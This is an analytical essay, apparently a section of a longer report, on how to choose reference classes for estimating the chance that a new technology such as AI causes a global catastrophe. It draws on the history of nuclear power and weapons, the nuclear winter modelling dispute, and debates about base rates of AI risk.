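There is good evidence that fear closed reactors. Italy shut its last one in 1990, partly in reaction to Chernobyl. WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group, counts four more places that have since abandoned nuclear power: Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan. Germany sped up its exit after Fukushima, and the European Union made Lithuania close its Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership, though safety was not the whole reason in every case. World nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012, and 18 Japanese reactors are still out of service. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of the seven permanent reactor closures in 2025 to political decisions.

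Fear also made new reactors more expensive. Ruttan describes how American regulators kept tightening safety rules from the early 1970s in response to the public's perception of risk. Companies had to change designs during construction, and the average building time rose to twelve years. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a plant of a given size quadrupled in little more than a decade. Ruttan was not sure that the changes had made reactors much safer.

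But reactors had cost problems before the rules became strict. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, expected nuclear plants to cost substantially more to build than large coal plants, and counted on cheap fuel to make up the difference. Builders did not get the savings they had expected from larger plants and experience, and they had to correct some early design errors. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the slump. Later, much more efficient gas turbines gave utilities a cheaper way to add capacity.

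China is a useful comparison because its government wants reactors and builds them quickly. The World Nuclear Association counts eleven reactors that started construction in 2025, nine of them in China, and one Chinese reactor that joined the grid that year took just over five years to build. Yet WISE International reports that the nuclear share of Chinese electricity peaked at 5.0% in 2021 and then fell for four years in a row. China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and about 275 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first eleven months of that year. Solar panels produce much less electricity per gigawatt over a year than reactors do, but the new panels should still produce more in total. Fear has had some influence in China too, since the government suspended approvals after Fukushima and has kept reactors away from inland sites, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason nuclear's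 share is so small.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion worldwide. To keep their 1996 share, reactors would have had to generate about 5,400 terawatt-hours in 2025, twice their actual output. Reactors in Germany, Japan, Taiwan, Lithuania and Italy together generate perhaps 400 to 450 terawatt-hours a year less than at their peaks, which is under a fifth of the shortfall. Most of the rest comes from reactors that nobody built. Fear probably stopped some of those too, partly by raising their cost, so the effects of fear and cost cannot be fully separated. Still, cost and cheaper alternatives seem to account for more of the stagnation than fear does, at least outside the countries that chose to close their plants.

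Reactors are also an awkward example of a dangerous technology that restriction kept off the list, because they are among the safe ones when judged by deaths per unit of electricity. People restricted reactors after a few frightening accidents, while coal, which kills far more people, spread across most of the world. If public fear is such a poor guide to danger, restriction will hold back some safe technologies along with the dangerous ones, and multiplying the odds by four is probably too large a correction. Doubling them instead would raise the 2.0% estimate to 3.9%. Nuclear weapons are a much better example, because hardly anyone disputes the danger that led governments to try to stop their spread.

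## Nuclear weapons: what catastrophe they could cause

Nuclear weapons have killed people in war only twice. The United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 70,000 to 140,000 in Hiroshima and from about 40,000 to 70,000 in Nagasaki. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the two cities.

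Even the highest estimate of deaths from the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, 210,000, was about 0.01% of humanity. American planes had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiary bombs. The case for treating nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for a technological catastrophe therefore depends on estimates of the damage from a much larger nuclear war, which has not happened.

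### Arsenals and direct deaths

The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al. 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running count, puts the total at about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia own 86% of them. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are due to be dismantled. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that 4,012 are deployed, of which a little over half could be launched at short notice.

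The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 15 kilotons. Modern warheads often yield 100 kilotons or more.

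The most widely quoted death tolls for a large war come from Xia and colleagues (2022), a study cited in *Extinction of the human species*. In its largest scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. The explosions kill 360 million people, or 5.4% of the study's population of 6.7 billion. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist and co-author of the study, gives a similar range in CISAC's announcement of a Stanford University lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He expects explosions in populated areas to kill up to hundreds of millions of people, and fallout to kill about a tenth as many.

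So blast, burns and fallout from even an attack this large would kill about 6% of humanity, below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. A full nuclear war would count as one only if enough survivors later died, mostly of hunger.

### How smoke could cause a famine

In the early 1980s scientists proposed the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that a nuclear war could starve people thousands of kilometres from any explosion. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites flammable material for kilometres around, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. With enough fuel, these fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a huge column of rising hot air draws in wind from all sides. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki.

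The rising air carries soot, and the effect on the climate depends heavily on how high the soot gets. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, above the rain. Soot also tends to climb, because sunlight heats the dark particles and they warm the surrounding air, which rises and carries them with it.

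Winds spread the soot around the world, and it blocks part of the sunlight. The land cools within weeks, less water evaporates, and less rain falls. Crops grow slowly and may not ripen before the cold returns. The smoke and the gases from the explosions would also damage the ozone layer, exposing people and plants to more ultraviolet light.

Xia's group fed six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Harvests of the main crops fell by 7% in the smallest scenario, and by around 90% after three or four years in the largest. The first five rows of the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is the attack with 4,400 warheads. The table's percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people in the study.

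| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million (14%) |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion (21%) |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion (31%) |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
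| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

On these figures, the threshold for a global catastrophe lies somewhere between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot. But the last column depends heavily on how people respond. Its figures are for a world in which countries stop trading food, people eat half of the grain they would normally feed to animals, and each country feeds as many of its people as it can while the rest get nothing.

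By the same method, a halt to trade would leave about 5% of people without food even if there were no war and harvests were normal. That is more than in the smallest war scenario, in which people eat some of the grain now fed to livestock. If countries shared all their food equally, gave people all of the livestock's grain and households wasted none, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The study leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which could save many lives. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could kill many people.

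### The dispute over soot

Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter disagree mostly about fires. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, a 2007 paper by the climate scientist Alan Robock's group, modelled the use of 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities. It assumed that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found significant cooling for years.

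In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested that assumption in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They modelled the same war between India and Pakistan but simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The cooling was much weaker than in the earlier work, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

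As a check, the Los Alamos group also simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere. The climate changed about as much as in previous studies, so the two groups largely agree on what high-altitude soot would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their different conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

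Robock's group objected that Reisner's group had used too little fuel and too much wind, simulated too short a period, and ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's group said that they had rerun the model with a range of fuel loads and that their wind was too light to prevent a firestorm. They argued that a short simulation was enough because the soot that could reach the upper atmosphere is produced early. They agreed that the heat from clouds needed more research.

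They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. This is a reasonable answer for that war, but it would be much less reassuring for a war between the United States and Russia, with thousands of larger warheads and many different kinds of city. A 100-kiloton warhead sets fire to a much bigger area than a 15-kiloton one, and bigger fires tend to send smoke higher.

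A third group got a result in between. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which also simulated the smoke plumes before modelling the climate, found that the effects would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in some earlier studies.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because a country that would starve itself by attacking first has less use for the weapons they design. Some of the university scientists want disarmament, which gives them a motive to find severe cooling. These motives are a reason to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence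 about how high smoke from the fires would rise.

### The National Academies report and newer models

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence at the request of the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It followed the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about urban fires and how people would respond. Because each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty grows along the chain. The committee did not say which group was right about soot or estimate how many people would die.

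The National Academies committee suggested four wars for future studies to model, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The largest is less than half the size of the 4,400-warhead attack. The committee assumed that a country would use only half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It also wanted researchers to include targets outside cities, which usually have less to burn. Both choices make 150 million tonnes of soot look more like a worst case than a typical result.

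Independent models are starting to appear. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. It simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot high over the United States and Russia and found long-lasting cooling. With 12 million tonnes, however, the world's surface was about 0.4°C warmer in the first summer, because the heated atmosphere sent more warmth down to the ground. Doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling in the sixth to fifteenth years, from about 0.2°C to 0.6°C, because a larger share of the soot reached the stratosphere and stayed there.

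*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear war between Russia and Ukraine. In the simulation, the tropical rain belt moved 2 to 6 degrees south, which delayed the climate's recovery.

These results support the claim that soot in the stratosphere would change the climate for years. They do not settle the argument with Los Alamos, at least in the Canadian case, because Cheung's group chose the amount and height of the soot rather than calculating them from fires. Many famine studies also share the same climate data, as the review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out, so they do not independently confirm it. *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) makes such data easier to use, which should help people find mistakes but will not reduce the dependence on a few models.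 A United Nations panel plans to publish an assessment in 2027.

### Global catastrophe, collapse and extinction

The claim that a full war between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe has good support and does not depend entirely on nuclear winter. If 4,400 warheads killed 6% of the world's population directly, about 270 million more deaths would bring the total to 10%. An end to international food trade could put more people than that at risk even if the weather stayed normal. The destruction of ports, refineries and fertiliser plants would add to the danger, as would any cooling.

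The claim is less certain for a smaller war. If the two countries used 2,000 warheads and aimed many of them at missile silos, far fewer people would die immediately, and the total would depend more on the famine. A war between India and Pakistan could fall above or below the threshold, depending mostly on which estimates of soot are right. The larger war is the relevant one for the Cold War near-launches, since most of them involved the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1986, those two countries held most of a global arsenal nearly six times the size of today's.

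It is much less clear that a full war would end civilisation, meaning that most of the world would lose working governments, industry and trade for generations. In the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, in most countries fewer than a quarter of people survive the second year, and it is hard to see how those countries could carry on as before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the fighting, because these systems are closely linked and have little spare capacity.

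The amount of soot a nuclear war would produce is very uncertain. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full war between the Cold War alliances. Most countries in South America and Africa would probably not be targets. European states survived the Black Death, although the plague left buildings, tools and fields intact and a nuclear war would not. Global collapse is plausible in the worst scenarios, but nobody has shown that it would be the usual result.

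Of the possible outcomes, human extinction has the weakest support. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly, though the war would leave people less able to deal with other threats. After the largest war in the famine study, about 1.4 billion people would still have food if they ate half the grain fed to livestock, though fewer would under the study's other assumptions about livestock. Australia does better than most countries because it grows a lot of wheat, and its wheat harvest falls little or rises in the model. Some researchers have begun to plan for such conditions. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, for example, considers how New Zealand could feed itself without trade.

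Toon is more pessimistic, and thinks that environmental change and social breakdown could kill nearly everyone on the planet. Toon compares the effects to those of the asteroid that wiped out about three-quarters of known species 66 million years ago, but adds that the asteroid's effects were more extreme. Even if nearly everyone died, a few million survivors in scattered places could have descendants, so fission should affect an estimate of extinction much less than an estimate of global catastrophe.

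### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first bomb considered whether it could cause human extinction by setting off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a fission explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the energy from each fusion led to more fusions, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, thought this was practically impossible, and by the time they tested a bomb in July 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos were satisfied that he was right.

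Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 laboratory report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would radiate away. Even with generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

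This calculation is a better reason to believe that bombs cannot ignite the air than the fact that none has done so yet, since the physics would be the same if nobody had ever tested one. But experts can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Calculations also cover only the dangers that people think to check. Scientists did not begin to study nuclear winter seriously until almost four decades after Hiroshima, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads.

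### Whether bombs and reactors are one technology

Reactors are very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, even counting their worst accidents, so it matters whether a forecaster may count reactors and leave out nuclear weapons.

The strongest reason to treat nuclear power and nuclear weapons as one technology is that a country able to make reactor fuel has already done much of the work of building a bomb. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Most reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need around 90%. Reaching reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade, because a plant has to process the most material in the early stages. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which chemists can extract for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

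Material from weapons can also be used in reactors. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted the uranium from about 20,000 warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.

On the other hand, reactors and weapons have different purposes, users and controls. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations, but only nine have nuclear weapons, and two of those, Israel and North Korea, have no nuclear power stations. International inspectors check that countries such as Japan do not divert fuel to weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) catalogues inventions of the past century, grouping the atomic bomb with assault rifles and jet aircraft, and nuclear power with fracking and solar power.

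Whether fission adds one entry or two to the standard list makes little direct difference to the estimate. With no catastrophes, the estimate is 1.9% either way. If a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity, it would be 1.5 / 26 (5.8%) with one entry and 1.5 / 27 (5.6%) with two.

The larger effect of counting fission as one technology or two is on what a forecaster can leave out. A forecaster can count the reactors and ignore the weapons only by treating them as separate technologies, and should then divide the other technologies in the same way, with separate entries for airliners and bombers and for merchant ships and warships. If every technology on the standard list had a civilian and a military half, there would be 50 entries including reactors and weapons, and a single nuclear catastrophe would give a base rate of 1.5 / 51, or 2.9%. Splitting only fission would give the weapons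 their own entry while the airplane's civilian and military uses still shared one.

Whether to count reactors separately from weapons depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Counting them separately makes sense when estimating the risk from a particular product, such as a power station. But people who use the standard list to judge AI as a whole are asking about a field of knowledge that both companies and armies will use, and for that question fission should be one entry that includes weapons.

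## Lists of dangerous technologies, and how to tell a rule from cherry-picking

A forecaster who thinks the economists' list is the wrong sample for measuring danger can instead list inventions that looked dangerous when they were new. Freitas-Groff did this for the risk of human extinction, starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Freitas-Groff wanted to find inventions that someone at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, but in practice picked those for which it seemed possible to construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe.

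A list like this partly avoids the selection effect that the history of reactors suggests, because an invention only has to be frightening to qualify, whether or not it spreads through the economy.

### Three ways of counting frightening inventions

None of the inventions caused extinction, so the estimate depends only on how many there are. For *n* inventions, the usual formula becomes 1 / (2 + 2*n*).

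Freitas-Groff tried three values of *n*. The first was the number of threatening inventions, counted separately. The second was the number of fairly distinct categories they fall into, apparently so that an invention and the later one that made it obsolete count only once. The third was an estimate of how many past inventions would have seemed threatening, based on Freitas-Groff's figure for the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk.

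The categories gave a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention. There must have been ten categories, since 1 / 0.045 is about 22 and 2 + 2 × 10 = 22. The other counts in the table come from the same arithmetic. The last column gives the extinction rate that would have made the chance of a ten-year record with no extinctions only 1%.

| What counts as one entry | Entries (for 10 years) | Estimate for 10 years | Estimate for 50 years | Rate that leaves a 1% chance of no extinctions |
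|---|---|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening inventions | 10 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| A single threatening invention | 91 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| A past invention, estimated from today's emerging technologies | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 46.1% |

The fifty-year estimates are higher because they are based on shorter lists. The figures imply nine categories and 81 separate inventions, presumably because the rest are less than fifty years old. The formula takes no account of time, so the longer period in which a disaster could happen does not raise the estimates.

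The highest ten-year estimate is about eleven times the lowest, although all three are based on the same history. Someone who wanted a low number could get one by counting the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the neutron bomb separately, even though there were no extinctions to leave out. Freitas-Groff reports all three results, so readers can at least see how much the estimate depends on this choice.

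Oddly, the method also makes a new invention look safer with each additional frightening invention a person can think of. This is partly reasonable, because a long run of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next alarm. But the earlier fears have to be about as well founded as the new one. A danger that a modern reader makes up for an old invention is weaker evidence than one that its inventors took seriously.

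### Whether fission is on the list

Freitas-Groff does not name the ten categories in the report. Nuclear weapons are probably in one of them, since the report elsewhere includes nuclear war among known extinction risks. If they are not, adding them as an eleventh category would lower the ten-year extinction estimate only from 4.5% to 4.2%, so including fission makes little difference to that estimate.

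That other part of the report gives a much lower figure for nuclear war, from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put the chance that nuclear war would end humanity, or end civilisation for good, at 5 in 10 million a year. Over fifty years that is 0.0025%, or one two-thousandth of the 5.0% that the count by category gives for a typical threatening invention over the same period. The gap illustrates how much of the 5.0% comes from the prior. Freitas-Groff gives the estimates from inventions far less weight than those based on other extinction threats or on what happens to animals when a more intelligent species appears.

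The rule about what people might have feared is also hard to apply to older inventions. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that people began to grasp only in the last couple of centuries that humanity could disappear forever. If so, hardly anyone in the fourteenth century could have feared that gunpowder would end the species. A stricter rule, requiring evidence that someone actually had the fear at the time, would shorten the list and raise the estimate.

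Fission would pass even the stricter rule. *Don’t Worry*, a blog post that discusses the 1946 Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, traces the idea that a nuclear reaction might blow up the world to the earliest years of the twentieth century, decades before anyone built a bomb. The fear had some basis, since fissile material occurs throughout the Earth and, after Leo Szilard's insight of 1933, a chain reaction was at least conceivable. The planet had never exploded by itself, but that did not rule out the danger, because engineers can create conditions that are rare in nature, for example by slowing neutrons down.

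### The complaint that people forget weapons

Elmore (2023), an advocate of pausing AI development, says in *The “technology” bucket error* that defenders of technological progress often forget nuclear bombs and chemical weapons when they list the technologies that proved the worriers wrong. They seem to keep weapons in a separate mental category, so they never count the harm from weapons against technology.

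More broadly, Elmore argues that "technology" is too mixed a category to predict anything, since it includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors, and computer viruses. If someone insists that AI is a technology and not a weapon or an "alien mind", Elmore asks how that helps them forecast. Elmore would rather use much narrower classes, such as other machine-learning models to predict AI's capabilities, and otherwise think directly about how a more intelligent entity might harm people.

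The replies to the post mostly accept that technologies differ, but disagree about what follows. Matthew Barnett defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override, much as most people think lying is wrong but allow exceptions. He saw no reason to make AI an exception because he had not seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe. Julian Hazell answered that a technology with a 90% chance of turning out wonderfully could still be far too dangerous if the other 10% was a catastrophe that would be hard to reverse. Another commenter, jackva, attributed the mistake more to ideology and culture than to individual reasoning, since few political traditions favour every technology except AI.

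In a final reply, Elmore was very positive about most technology but unsure how the whole category would look after adding weapons, some of which carry a small chance of extreme harm. Elmore was right to be unsure about this. Barnett's rule of thumb concerns what technology usually does, but a base rate of catastrophe concerns rare cases, and a technology that is good on average can still account for most of the risk.

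Elmore's post describes nuclear bombs and chemical weapons as technologies that governments have successfully banned or restricted. This is fair for chemical weapons, since nearly every country has joined a treaty against them. The evidence is weaker for nuclear bombs, because nine countries own them and none of the nine has given up its arsenal. And if nuclear weapons have not caused a global catastrophe partly because governments kept them from spreading, their record is poor evidence about a similarly dangerous technology that companies can sell to anyone.

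### Four tests of an inclusion rule

Choosing cases because of how they turned out is cherry-picking, and an inclusion rule is supposed to prevent it. Four tests help to show whether a rule does that or is only an excuse:

- The forecaster stated the rule before checking the outcomes, as medical researchers decide which patients to count before they see who recovered.
- The rule applies to every candidate, and not just to the awkward one.
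- The rule selects technologies by something that makes the new case risky.
- The forecaster would keep the rule if it gave the opposite result.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar wrote their rule to explain economic growth, without regard to catastrophes. But a forecaster who borrows their list has several to choose from and already knows that none of the 24 technologies on this one caused a global catastrophe, so that knowledge may have influenced the choice.

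The economists also applied their criteria fairly consistently, apart from doubtful cases such as lasers and screws. Informal lists are much worse, because if someone names half a dozen famous technologies without saying how they chose them, nobody can check whether a single test would include electricity and exclude fission.

The clearest problem with leaving fission out is relevance. Wide use helps explain why electricity made people richer, but it has no obvious connection with whether a technology could kill a tenth of humanity. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* suggests a more relevant test, that something with a global impact must either start on a global scale or have a way to reach it, such as copying itself or coordinating many people. It lists nuclear weapons as a dangerous technology because their effects resemble those of natural disasters and they make the worst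 possible war much worse.

Suppose instead that a nuclear war in the 1960s had killed a tenth of humanity. An economist could still reasonably have left the bomb out of a history of growth, but a forecaster who left it out would have had to report that no major technology had ever caused a catastrophe. It is hard to believe that any forecaster would have done this, which suggests that people are comfortable leaving fission out partly because the war didn't happen. The exclusion is sound for someone who only wants to know about products that spread through the economy, since that person could have kept the rule even after the war.

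Adding only fission isn't much better. People usually think of fission because they know about Hiroshima and the Cold War, so they have chosen it with the outcome in mind. Fission is relevant, but any rule that includes nuclear weapons because they transformed war should also include gunpowder and probably poison gas, neither of which has caused a global catastrophe.

Including gunpowder and poison gas for consistency lowers the estimate by only about 7%, whatever score fission gets. With fission alone added, the standard list has 25 entries and the formula divides by 26. With all three added, the list has 27 entries and the formula divides by 28.

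People who want to add fission to the list should be willing to do so even if it scores 0, which would lower the estimate slightly. Anyone who would include it only with a high score is choosing what belongs on the list by its effect on the estimate. It is better to decide whether fission belongs before arguing about its score.

The most relevant rule would include only technologies that could kill a tenth of humanity within a few years. But that list might contain just nuclear and biological weapons, and two entries without a catastrophe give an estimate of 0.5 / 3, or 16.7%, which comes almost entirely from the prior. A broader rule would add many more cases, but they would tell us little about the danger.

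### Bombers, poison gas and smallpox

A list that counts nuclear weapons against fission should also count bombers against aircraft. Bombing from the air killed perhaps one or two million people in the Second World War, under 0.1% of humanity, so the airplane still scores 0 with its military uses included.

Chemistry is similar. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and Nazi Germany later murdered around a million people with a cyanide-based pesticide, most of them at Auschwitz. These were terrible crimes, but both were far below the threshold. Chemistry is not on the standard list, and one could object that it is a whole science, more comparable to nuclear physics than to fission. A forecaster could instead enter synthetic chemicals, a category that includes fertiliser, medicines and poison gas, and the score would still be 0.

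Counting military uses consistently therefore doesn't change the number of past catastrophes. It could inflate the count if a catastrophe involved several technologies. American aircraft carried the bombs to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a nuclear war today would also involve missiles and computers. Counting such a war once each for fission, aircraft, missiles and computers would turn one catastrophe into four.

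A reasonable solution is to count the catastrophe against the technology the attackers could least do without. If they had no aircraft, they could send warheads by missile or submarine. If they had aircraft and missiles but only ordinary explosives, they could still destroy cities, but they would find it extremely hard to kill a tenth of humanity within a few years, so the catastrophe should count against fission.

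Consistency matters more once a forecaster gives fission a score above 0 for disasters that nearly happened, because other technologies, most obviously biotechnology, have had dangerous moments too. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that it had produced smallpox by the tonne. Smallpox spread from person to person and killed about three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so that accident could not have become a global catastrophe, but a smallpox leak would have been much more dangerous.

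Biotechnology is already on the standard list, with a score of 0. A forecaster who counts fission as a partial catastrophe because of its narrow escapes should also look for narrow escapes in the history of biotechnology. Those may well be less serious, and historians know less about them, which justifies a lower score but not ignoring them.

### Whether AI is more like electricity or fission

Electricity is the better comparison for how AI is used. Companies sell AI for writing, programming, customer service and many other jobs, and it can help with further inventions, while nuclear weapons have one purpose and only governments own them. But fission is the better comparison for AI's risks, because nobody expects electricity by itself to kill a tenth of humanity.

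*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs, matter strategically and could do harm on a huge scale. They also point to large differences. AI is mostly software, companies have developed much of it, and it changes quickly. People disagree more about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Governments can track advanced chips somewhat as they track uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it, which has no real equivalent in the nuclear case.

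Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and shows which policies have failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, since statesmen in the 1940s considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify counting fission in a base rate. Policymakers designing treaties can learn from the differences between AI and fission, but for forecasters those differences only make fission's record weaker evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

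CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that this comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous, and its subtitle suggests "nuclear winter" as a better one. Slower, less direct harm would still count as a global catastrophe if it killed enough people within a few years, as the famine after a nuclear war might.

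Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and to earlier computing in how it develops. On this view, AI's typical effects may be fairly predictable even though it carries a small chance of something extreme. Using several comparisons seems sensible, and it means that the best one depends on the question. Electricity is a better guide to how AI will change offices, while fission is a better guide to how a government might treat a technology that could decide a war.

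Someone who puts AI in both classes could average them. Giving 80% of the weight to the standard list (2.0%) and 20% to the list of nuclear and biological weapons (16.7%) produces:

0.8 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 16.7% = 4.9%

Two-thirds of the result comes from the class with the smaller weight, which has only two entries. So the average mostly reflects the prior, even for someone who thinks AI is much more like electricity.

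Averaging the two classes also leaves out the more worrying possibility that AI could combine them. Electricity spread everywhere but could not kill on the scale of nuclear weapons, which are harder to spread because they need rare materials and large factories. Makrehchi notes that AI models spread cheaply once their developers release them. If AI had both the reach of electricity and the destructive power of nuclear weapons, we could not predict the outcome from either record, and the true risk could be higher than either class suggests. Biotechnology is probably the closest precedent on the standard list, since many companies use it and it could produce a pathogen that kills millions, but it is too new to have much of a record.

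By 1945, about 19 of the 24 technologies on the standard list were already in use, and none had caused a global catastrophe. The formula would have given fission a 0.5 / 20 chance, or 2.5%, of causing one. That might have been a decent guess, but it would have relied on technologies such as the wheel and the printing press, which offered almost no evidence about the bomb. The size of the explosion and the willingness of governments to destroy cities were much better evidence, and the base rate included neither.

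### The objection that no reference class is good enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better list would not solve this problem, because extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no reference class can give a usable probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since there is never one correct reference class. For car insurance, the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, Philip Tetlock suggested that they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction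 is much further from any precedent than that. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Steinhardt's curve for mass deaths similarly relies on many smaller events. But human societies don't follow laws as simple as those governing asteroids, and there is no comparable set of small AI takeovers to extrapolate from.

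They also don't think a good track record would justify someone's risk estimate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring method, telling with 95% confidence which one is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Someone who rates a one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less, and neither group's record could settle who was right.

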